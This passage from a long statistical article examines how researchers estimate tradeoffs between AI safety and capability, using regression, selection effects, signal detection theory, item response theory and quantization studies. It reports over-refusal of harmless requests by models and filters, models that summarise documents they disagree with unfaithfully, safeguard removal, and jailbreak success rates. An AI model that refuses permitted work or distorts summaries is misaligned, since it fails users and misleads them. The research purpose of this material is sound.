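Chance alone could explain the first result. If two scores are unrelated, seven independent models will show a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The researchers also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in either direction, which is about what we would expect from unrelated scores.

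Adding more models reduces the problem slowly. When the true correlation is zero, the correlation in a sample of n independent models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For 18 models this is about 0.24, and 95% of samples fall within about 0.47 of zero. The table gives this range for other numbers of models, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores.

| Independent models | Range of 95% of correlations if the true value is zero |
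|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to +0.75 |
| 12 | −0.58 to +0.58 |
| 18 | −0.47 to +0.47 |
| 26 | −0.39 to +0.39 |
| 53 | −0.27 to +0.27 |

The +0.02 result therefore doesn't prove that the two scores are unrelated. A moderate tradeoff or a moderate positive relationship could also produce it.

The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related, as in *Safetywashing*. Six of the 18 come from OpenAI, three from Meta and three from Mistral. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

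Shared ancestry can widen the range of correlations that chance alone produces. Suppose 18 models come from six developers, three from each, and 80% of the variance in each score lies between developers. Each model shares its developer with two others in the sample. If the two scores are unrelated, this increases the variance of their correlation by a factor of about 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.28. The 95% range widens from ±0.47 to about ±0.7, roughly what eight independent models would give.

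Other correlations in the audit also changed as the researchers added models. The correlation between MMLU scores and correctly labelling harmless records fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 among 21 models, which might suggest that more capable models behave worse, but it was −0.16 after the researchers added 19 more. They could not tell whether the added models really differed from the original ones, because the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78.

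Averaging over more questions per model would do little to stabilize the correlation. On most of the audit's tests, a model's rank hardly changed when the researchers resampled the questions, so the instability came mainly from the choice of models. A researcher can therefore measure every model precisely and still find a correlation that would disappear with a different set of models.

### Which models get released

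Comparisons of finished models usually leave out the versions that developers trained but decided not to release. This omission can produce a negative correlation between safety and capability scores even if the scores are unrelated among all the versions.

Suppose a developer trains nine candidates, one for each combination of 50, 70 or 90 on capability with 50, 70 or 90 on safety. The correlation between the two scores is zero. The developer releases only the candidates whose scores add up to at least 140, which excludes the one with 50 on both and the two with 50 on one and 70 on the other. Among the six released models, the correlation is −0.5. A released model with 50 on capability must have 90 on safety to reach 140. Statisticians call this kind of correlation, produced by selection, Berkson's paradox.

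The effect can be large enough to hide a real positive relationship. If both scores are bell-shaped with equal variances, and developers release the half of their candidates with the higher combined scores, a correlation of zero among all candidates becomes −0.47 among the released ones. A correlation of +0.3 becomes −0.19, and one of +0.47 falls to about zero.

The negative correlation arises because, under this release rule, high capability can make up for low safety, and the reverse. If the developer instead required at least 70 on each score, it would release four of the nine candidates, and the correlation between their scores would still be zero. A company with a firm minimum for safety would therefore distort the correlation less than one that weighed the two scores against each other.

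Researchers can add further selection when they choose which models to test. If models attract attention for being unusually capable or unusually safe, a sample of well-known models will contain few that are neither. Models can also be removed for technical reasons. *Safety, or Just Capability?* excluded models that gave too few valid answers. For example, it excluded GPT-5 from R-Judge because only 20.1% of its verdicts were valid.

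Outsiders can't tell how much developers' choices about which models to release affect the published correlations, because developers rarely publish scores for the candidate models they reject. A developer could find out from its own records by calculating the correlation twice, once for all its candidates and once for those it released.

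## Comparisons within model families and statistical adjustment

Models in one family share a developer, a design and usually much of their training data. Comparing them only with one another removes the influence of whatever they share, even if nobody has recorded it. How to interpret the comparison then depends on why the models differ. Usually they differ in size, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much capability developers give up by making a model safer.

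### Fixed effects and the within-between regression

Take two invented families, Hazel and Rowan, with three models each. The table gives capability, then safety.

| Family | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 40 / 54 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 46 | 50 / 50 |
| Rowan | 70 / 69 | 80 / 65 | 90 / 61 | 80 / 65 |

An ordinary regression line through all six models rises by 0.29 points of safety for each point of capability. A fixed-effects regression first subtracts each family's average scores from its models' scores. Model 3 in each family is then 10 points above its family's average on capability and 4 points below it on safety, and the line through the six adjusted points falls by 0.4 points of safety for each point of capability.

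The within-between regression estimates both relationships at once:

y = α + βB·x̄ + βW·(x − x̄) + error

Here y is a model's safety score, x is its capability score, and x̄ is the average capability of its family.

- βB compares families. Rowan's average is 30 points higher on capability and 15 points higher on safety, so βB is 0.5.
- βW compares models with their own family's average. It is −0.4, the same as the fixed-effects slope.
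- α is the constant, 25 in this example.

For Hazel's third model, the equation gives 25 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 46. The ordinary slope of 0.29 is a weighted average of βB and βW. The between-family slope, βB, gets 77% of the weight because 77% of the variance in capability lies between the families.

In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak proposed an equivalent version that uses each unit's raw score:

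y = α + βW·x + (βB − βW)·x̄ + error

The coefficient on the family average is now 0.9. If two models have the same capability score but one comes from a family whose average is a point higher, we would expect that model to score 0.9 points higher on safety. A coefficient of zero would mean the two slopes agree, so analysts use this coefficient to test whether differences between groups distort the ordinary regression.

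The method has limits even in this simple example. A line through two family averages always fits perfectly, so we can't use these data to estimate how uncertain the 0.5 is. More importantly, the meaning of the −0.4 depends on how Hazel's three models differ. It reflects a tradeoff if they differ only in how much safety training they had, but if they differ only in size, it shows how safety changes with size.

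### Removing averages from real scores

*XL-SafetyBench* (May 2026) removes two sets of averages at once. It measures language ability with 500 general-knowledge questions, which ten leading models each answered in ten languages. It also measures how often attacks succeeded and how often the models noticed a culturally sensitive detail buried in a larger request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye.

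| Correlation of language ability with | All 100 model-language pairs | After removing model and language averages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Cultural sensitivity | +0.84 | +0.23 |

Suppose a model averages 90% on the knowledge questions, and models generally do 3 points worse in Korean than in other languages. We would expect it to score 87% in Korean, so a score of 88% counts as +1. The adjusted correlation shows whether a model that does better than expected on knowledge in a language also does better than expected on safety in that language.

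"Within" here means one model across languages, not one model given more safety training. Each model's weights are the same in all ten languages, so the result cannot show whether safety training reduces capability. It shows that most of the original correlations came from differences between models and between languages. For example, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3.

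The adjustment also makes measurement error matter more. The languages' average knowledge scores differ by less than 5 points, and a single model's score in one language is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Once the averages are removed, noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation, which pulls the correlations towards zero.

A common within-group figure can also hide groups that behave differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* published scores for 18 models on GPQA, the science test, and on AgentHarm, the test of malicious tasks. Across all 18, the Pearson correlation between GPQA and AgentHarm safety is +0.16. Removing each developer's averages raises it to +0.28, but the developers differ widely:

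| Developer | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | +0.97 |
| Meta | 3 | −0.78 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.75 |

Three models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but +0.28 describes none of these developers well. Four other developers have only one model each in the data. Those models contribute nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, because a developer's only model cannot deviate from that developer's average.

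Two of Meta's models also have very different safety scores despite having the same number of weights and similar GPQA scores. Llama 3.1 70B scores 46.7% on GPQA and 0.78 on safety, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 50.0% and 0.39.

### The base model as a confounder

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A strong base can raise the scores of its fine-tuned versions on every test, so two abilities may rise together across the collection even if training one has no effect on the other. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the shared base as a confounder. It uses scores for more than 1,500 models on six capability benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

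Separate analyses of the descendants of eight common base models showed nearly the same main patterns of variation in scores for five bases, but clearly different patterns for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A single analysis of the whole leaderboard had hidden these differences. In a test that reconstructed deleted scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, using only other descendants of that base gave notably smaller errors than using the whole leaderboard.

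Jin and colleagues then looked for a causal structure that held within each of four bases. They concluded that general reasoning improves instruction following, which in turn improves advanced mathematics. To test whether instruction following improves mathematics, they trained base models on the prompts from the instruction-following benchmark.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Advanced mathematics, before and after |
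|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics performance improved only in the two Qwen models. This is weak evidence for a general link, but it supports the team's advice to name the exact checkpoint behind any claim about fine-tuning.

The structure also depends on which base models the analysis includes. The project page for *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that when the team added two smaller base models, the factor that had represented general reasoning instead represented a tradeoff between general reasoning and instruction following. An apparent tradeoff can therefore depend on the choice of models even after researchers control for the base model.

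Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use a different method to adjust the scores of more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They point out that many entries are not independent, because they are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few originals. They use a mixed-effects model to give each group of contributors its own baseline, but they assume that the baselines follow a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for model architecture.

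After adjusting for size and contributor, Hardy and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions was associated with better instruction following but worse "soft reasoning", which they suggest may be an alignment tax. The evidence for the loss is weak, since it scored 0.47 on their 0-to-1 index of effect stability, while the gain scored 0.99. They also separated out general ability, so the loss means that these models did worse at soft reasoning than their general ability would predict, not necessarily worse than before the training.

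Families can also be defined by their later training. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a separate baseline for each family on each skill, and treats the Yi-1.5 base models and the chat models made from them as two families. The chat family is clearly better at following instructions. Because both families share the same pretraining, this gap is better evidence of the effects of later training than a gap between two companies' models would be.

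None of these leaderboard analyses includes a safety test. Controlling for the base model in a safety comparison would remove differences in pretraining, but developers who fine-tune the same base may still differ in skill, data and effort.

### Larger models in the same family

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tested whether models accurately summarise documents they disagree with. Each of the 940 documents has two versions that differ only in the central claim. In one version, the claim conflicts with what models are likely to believe. A summary is faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a separate disclaimer. The gap is the percentage of faithful summaries for the non-conflicting version minus the percentage for the conflicting version, so a larger gap is worse. This is close to a measure of honesty, although the paper treats it as separate from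 safety.

The gap grew with model size in three families. It rose from 7.2 to 26.1 percentage points between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, from 11.3 to 24.7 between the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3, and from 23.2 to 31.4 between the 8B and 70B versions of Tulu-3. But Tulu-3's intermediate checkpoints show that the effect of size depends on training.

| Tulu-3 after | Gap at 8B | Gap at 70B |
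|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Final stage | 23.2 | 31.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model had a slightly smaller gap. The order reversed only after the models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues call the pattern a "reverse scaling law", but in this family it depends on both scale and training method.

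Measures of safety can also change with model size simply because larger models know more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models that have their safeguards with versions that have had them removed. It multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Suppose safeguards reduce willingness from 95% to 5% in both a small model that scores 40% on the harmless questions and a large one that scores 80%. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's result from 2% to 38% and the large one's from 4% to 76%. The gap doubles from 36 points to 72, even though the safeguards affect willingness equally. In the toolkit's case study, the gap widened with size in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* cautions that two families are too few to generalise from.

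Other comparisons within families follow successive releases, which may differ in size, data and training at once. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 13 families and found that newer Qwen models resisted attacks much better than their predecessors, with a similar trend in the Mistral and GLM families. But models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model were consistently less safe than they had been before that training.

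*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, found that large gains in capability brought little or no gain in safety:

| Comparison | Change in capability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |

The Claude comparison changes both the product tier and the version number, so we can't attribute the results to size alone.

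Safety may also vary too little within a family to give a reliable slope. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rates at which models refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. The paper suggests that post-training goals matter more than scale. However, with so few generations per family, the differences between the families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

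We also can't assume that the slope of safety against capability in one model family applies to another. *InvThink* (2025) compared prompting methods meant to make models safer. As models became more capable, the differences between methods persisted or widened in Google's models, disappeared in OpenAI's and stayed about the same in Anthropic's.

### What a size series cannot show

Models in a size series are trained with roughly the same recipe but different amounts of resources, so comparing them shows how scale affects safety and capability. To find out how much safety work reduces capability, we need to compare models trained with the same resources but different amounts of safety work.

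Suppose that, in the single-budget model, a developer makes AI models in three sizes, with budgets of 50, 100 and 200, and always allocates 20% of the budget to safety.

| Budget | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 |

Safety rises by a quarter of a point for every point of capability, and a fixed-effects regression would give exactly that slope. Yet at any one size, each extra point of safety means giving up a point of capability. The within-family slope is positive because the models with more resources do better on both, which can also make the slope between companies positive.

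Some safety scores fall with model size simply because larger models know more about dangerous biology, so a negative slope among models of different sizes in the same family isn't evidence of a tradeoff either.

Controlling for size as well as family does not solve the problem. If the developer used one recipe at every size, holding size fixed leaves nothing to compare. If it used several recipes, as Meta may have done with its two 70B models, the comparison is useful only if we know what else changed.

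### Records of effort and resources

Cross-model data would be more informative if developers recorded each model's total budget and how much of it went to safety. An analyst could then compare models with equal total budgets but different safety spending. In the single-budget model, a regression of capability on total budget and safety spending would recover the true loss of one point of capability per unit of safety.

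The records would have to be accurate, though. The table assumes that budgets average 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and that safety shares average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It shows what the regression estimates would be if the recorded budgets contained random errors but safety spending were recorded perfectly.

| Standard deviation of errors in recorded budgets | Estimated change in capability per unit of safety |
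|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.43 |
| 20 | +0.53 |

Errors in the recorded budgets equal to a fifth of the average budget reverse the sign of the estimated effect of safety spending on capability. Richer developers spend more on safety, so that estimate includes benefits that came from unrecorded money. Outside estimates of training compute could easily be this far off.

Even with perfect records, the analyst would have to put staff time, data and chips on one scale. The analyst would also have to assume that developers who spend more on safety aren't also better at training models, and that developers don't adjust their spending in response to results. If a developer adds safety work because a model turns out to be unusually capable, the analyst could wrongly conclude from the regression that the work made the model more capable.

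### Estimating the frontier

An ordinary regression describes the average model rather than the frontier, which is the set of best achievable combinations of safety and capability. Economists face a similar problem when they compare firms that differ in efficiency. They sometimes use data envelopment analysis, which draws a boundary around the best observed results for given resources, or stochastic frontier analysis, which also allows for random measurement error.

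Of the 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, four are undominated on GPQA and AgentHarm safety, meaning that no other model beats them on both: Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and o3-mini. From the first to the last, GPQA rises from 30.4% to 77.2% while safety falls from 0.89 to 0.77. This decline alone doesn't show a tradeoff, because safety always falls as capability rises among undominated models. Any model beaten on both scores is excluded, so even random scores would produce the same pattern. These four models also used very different resources, so the line through them is not the frontier of any one developer.

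A better estimate would compare models with similar resources and measure the slope of the boundary. It would still be accurate only if some developers in the data are close to the true frontier. If all of them overlooked a safety method that needs few resources, the estimated boundary would lie too far inside the true one. Lucky test results push the estimate too far out, because the boundary follows the highest scores. Stochastic frontier analysis can correct for luck only by assuming how luck and inefficiency are distributed.

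### Policy changes that shift safety effort

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes one factor for some units and not for others. For example, a law might require extra safety training from developers in one country. Suppose that over the next year, their models' average safety score rises by 12 points and their capability score by 10, while elsewhere safety rises by 4 and capability by 12. Subtracting the changes elsewhere leaves a gain of 8 points in safety and a loss of 2 in capability, or a quarter of a point of capability lost per point of safety gained.

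This calculation assumes that, without the law, both groups of developers would have improved by the same amounts, even if they started with different resources or skill. It also assumes that the law affects capability only through safety effort. If the law also delayed releases, drove away staff or took money from research to pay for lawyers, the 2 points would include those effects too. Developers who moved abroad or withheld their weaker models would change which models the comparison includes.

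If the law applied to only a handful of companies, a small effect would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in their progress. The estimate would apply only to developers that the law forced to do more safety training. A company that already did extensive safety training might lose either more or less capability than they did from another round.

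## Changing the settings of one finished model

An experimenter can rule out differences in budget, skill and training data by changing only how one finished model runs. The clearest tradeoff in such experiments is that making a model, or the filter around it, refuse more of the harmful requests usually makes the system refuse more of the harmless ones too.

### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, explains why. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request that scores above a threshold t. The scores of harmless requests follow a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1). The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve moved up by d′ ("d prime"), so d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request. The model refuses a share Φ(d′ − t) of the harmful requests and Φ(−t) of the harmless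 ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| d′ | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (midway) | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 (stricter) | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 (midway) | 93% | 7% |

With a threshold stricter by 0.5, the weaker model catches 9 more of every 100 harmful requests but also refuses 15 more of every 100 harmless ones. The model with a d′ of 3 also catches 93% of harmful requests, and it refuses fewer harmless ones than the weaker model does at either threshold. Among models that differ only in threshold, those that catch more harmful requests therefore also refuse more harmless ones, but a model with a higher d′ can do better on both.

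For a fixed d′, the possible thresholds trace out a frontier whose slope at threshold t is e^(d′(t − d′/2)). The slope is the number of extra percentage points of harmful requests a model refuses for each extra percentage point of harmless ones. With a d′ of 2, it is 2.7 at a loose threshold of 1.5, 1 at the midway threshold of 1, and 0.37 at a strict threshold of 0.5. The stricter a model already is, the more additional harmless requests it must refuse to catch another percentage point of harmful ones.

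### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote eight kinds of system prompt, some of which put answering first and others refusing, at three levels of detail. They gave them to 13 models and kept each model's requests the same throughout. From the shares of harmful requests (H) and harmless requests (F) that a model refused, they calculated

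d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of Φ. The number c is the distance of the threshold from the midway point, and a lower c means a stricter model. Refusal rates of 93% and 31%, for example, give a d′ of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a c of −0.5.

The prompts mainly moved the threshold. All 13 models were stricter when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering, with an average c of 0.30 compared with 0.55. In a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this change would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. More detailed prompts also made the models stricter, but d′ only rose from 2.36 for vague prompts to 2.41 for the most detailed. What the prompt emphasised had a small effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 when the emphasis was on answering and 2.25 when it was on evidence.

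d′ varied far more between models than between prompts. The models are hard to rank, though, because d′ depends on the difficulty of the requests, and the three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others were tested on 850.

### Tightening a filter

A filter's suspicion score is often an actual number. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) puts Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, in front of a small Qwen model. Jev gave "What is suicide?" a harm score of 0.59 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" a score of 0.47, so any threshold strict enough to block the second question also blocks the first.

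*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares its filter with others on a benchmark that includes borderline requests. One of these, Qwen3Guard, labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict setting flags controversial text and its loose setting does not. The table combines results from both studies, with d′ calculated from the two rates. Qwen3Guard's rates for harmful requests are calculated from its published F1 scores.

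| Filter | Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen model alone) | | 26.8% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| Jev | Blocks at 0.765 | 95.4% | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Jev | Blocks at 0.5 | 97.6% | 10.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Loose | 50% | 5.9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | Strict | 86% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| Iris Content Guard | 5% limit on false alarms | 78.6% | 5% | 2.4 |
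| Iris Content Guard | 10% limit on false alarms | 88.6% | 10% | 2.5 |

Within each filter, d′ stays nearly constant as the setting changes, as the theory predicts. Adding Jev to the unprotected model doubled d′, presumably because Jev detects harmful requests that the small model misses. At its stricter setting, Iris Content Guard stops slightly more harmful requests than strict Qwen3Guard and about a third as many harmless ones. However, the benchmark uses Iris's own definition of harm, which Qwen3Guard never received. The two studies used different requests, so their values of d′ are not comparable.

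The tradeoff from tightening a filter also depends on the requests it receives. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari moved Jev's threshold from 0.765 to 0.5, Jev stopped another 6.8% of the harmless requests but only another 2.2% of the harmful ones. Most of the harmful requests were so blatant that both settings stopped nearly all of them. Among the 200 harmful requests written as contrasts to the harmless ones, the stricter setting stopped another 7%, about the same as the increase for harmless requests.

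The bell curves fit some systems badly. Ovalle and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, to judge the requests. It caught 87% of the harmful ones with a 10% limit on false alarms but only 47% with a 5% limit. Such models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so an operator has few useful thresholds.

Wrong refusals are much rarer in ordinary use, where few harmless requests look dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early version of its filters raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor is more robust to attacks and has a much lower refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts that rate at 0.05% of production traffic. A looser threshold could not have produced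 both improvements, so the new filter must be better at separating harmful from harmless requests.

For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead moved the threshold at which its filters block a request. It deliberately sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the filters at launch blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

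Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the harmless prompts in the newer FalseReject. In the same paper, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. About three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter, which a company can adjust without retraining the model.

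### The same pattern across 192 models

If finished models differ mostly in their refusal thresholds, those that refuse more harmful requests should also answer fewer harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across 192 models and eight safety benchmarks.

Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. The probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

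1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question distinguishes between models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 2 and the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis identifies a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two factors were better than three by some of their statistical criteria, but one was clearly too few.

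Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with answering the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77. Many of the models are related, but the true correlations are probably still negative. Even if the 134 models were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the 95% interval around −0.67 would run from about −0.83 to −0.41. Desai and colleagues saw the same tendency among their 53 models.

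Signal detection helps to interpret these correlations. On the z scale, a model's success at refusing harmful requests is d′/2 − c, and its success at answering harmless ones is d′/2 + c. The covariance of the two across models is therefore

Var(d′/2) − Var(c).

If separation (d′) and threshold (c) are uncorrelated across models, the correlation is negative when c varies more than d′/2 does. A correlation of −0.7 then means that c accounts for about 85% of the combined variance and d′/2 for 15%. This estimate is rough, because the benchmarks use different requests and item response theory has its own scale, but it suggests that these models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell requests apart.

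The formula has the same structure as the single-budget model, with d′ in place of the budget. Large differences in d′ would hide this tradeoff, just as large differences in budget can hide one between safety and capability. A later set of models, some from developers with much better methods, could show a positive correlation even if moving the threshold of each model still involved the same tradeoff.

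The correlations also do not show how much usefulness a particular model would lose by becoming stricter, since that depends on its d′ and current threshold. They do not show whether a developer could raise d′, for example with training that improves both refusal and usefulness.

An average safety score can hide the tradeoff. Suppose a benchmark suite has five tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones. The model with a d′ of 2 and a midway threshold scores 84 on all six. With the stricter threshold, it scores 93 on the five refusal tests and 69 on the other, so its average rises to 89 even though it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any average.

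### Usefulness and skill

Refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful but doesn't make it less capable, so the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard don't show that safer models are less capable.

The study has no general capability score. The closest substitute is TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions on which scores rose with capability among the chat models in *Safetywashing*. The evidence is mixed. The truthfulness factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, but one of the tests of refusing harmful requests had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is also a narrow measure of skill.

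A strict threshold can still lower a capability score if the test contains questions that look dangerous. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it doesn't refuse, and refuses harmless questions that look dangerous at the rates in the first table. The stricter threshold would cut its score from 67% to 55% on a cybersecurity test where every question looks dangerous, but by only about 0.6 points on a general test where 5% of them look dangerous. An analyst can detect this effect by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

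For users, the effect can be the same as if the model had lost skill. A biologist who used Fable 5 at launch got answers from a weaker model, regardless of Fable 5's own ability.

### Compressing a model

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. It changes the weights slightly but involves no new safety training. Unlike a threshold, it can reduce the model's skill as well as change its refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether an operator can assume that a compressed model is still safe if it still writes well.

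The study compared 45 compressed versions of six small models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, with the original or the most precise version available. Some came from a series of formats with progressively lower precision, and 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The quality measures covered the text's coherence and its similarity to reference answers. The safety measures covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

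Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety within each model, using 36 pairs of measures. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference answer, rose with refusal in three models and fell in the other three. A correlation pooled over all the models must therefore have the wrong sign for at least one of them.

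These splits are weak evidence that the models differ. Each model has at most nine versions, so its correlations are very noisy. If quality and safety were unrelated in every model, six random signs would all agree only one time in 32, so nearly all the pairs would split anyway. Kadadekar is wrong to call the result a direct instance of Simpson's paradox, because the correlations differ in sign between subgroups.

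The individual versions give more convincing evidence. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while BERTScore fell by less than 2 or rose. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Compression | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
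| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lowest precision in the series | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The size of the losses depends partly on how refusals are counted. According to one AI judge's labels, the largest change in refusal rate was 51 points for GPTQ and 57 for AWQ. All nine versions still met the criteria when a second AI judge relabelled a large sample. Milder compression did little harm. Refusal rates based on the first judge's labels changed by less than 3 points in the three most precise compressed formats.

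In the first row, quality rose as refusal collapsed. This is weak evidence of a tradeoff between safety and capability, because BERTScore measures resemblance to a reference text, and rounding a model's weights is unlikely to make it more skilled. In the Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral rows, quality stayed about the same, so the operator gave up safety only for lower memory use. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, both quality and safety collapsed under AWQ and GPTQ.

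Kadadekar did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so we can't tell whether compression loosened the threshold or reduced d′. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 and a midway threshold goes from refusing 84% of harmful requests to refusing 50%. If only the threshold moved, the model now refuses 2% of harmless requests instead of 16%, which makes it more useful. If d′ fell to 1 because harmful requests now look more like harmless ones, the model still refuses 16% of harmless requests and is less safe without being more useful.

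## One model before and after safety training

To measure how much safety training itself reduces a model's capability, researchers run the same capability tests on a checkpoint before and after the training. The drop in the score is called the alignment tax.

In *SAVeR²*, which presents a method for making reasoning models safer, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the tax to zero whenever the capability score rises. This biases the average tax upward. If safety training had no real effect and chance changed the scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax over many models would be about 0.8 points by their definition, but 0 by the ordinary one, which counts gains as negative taxes.

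### From human feedback to reasoning models

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the idea back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand adversarial noise. Early work on language models mostly studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021.

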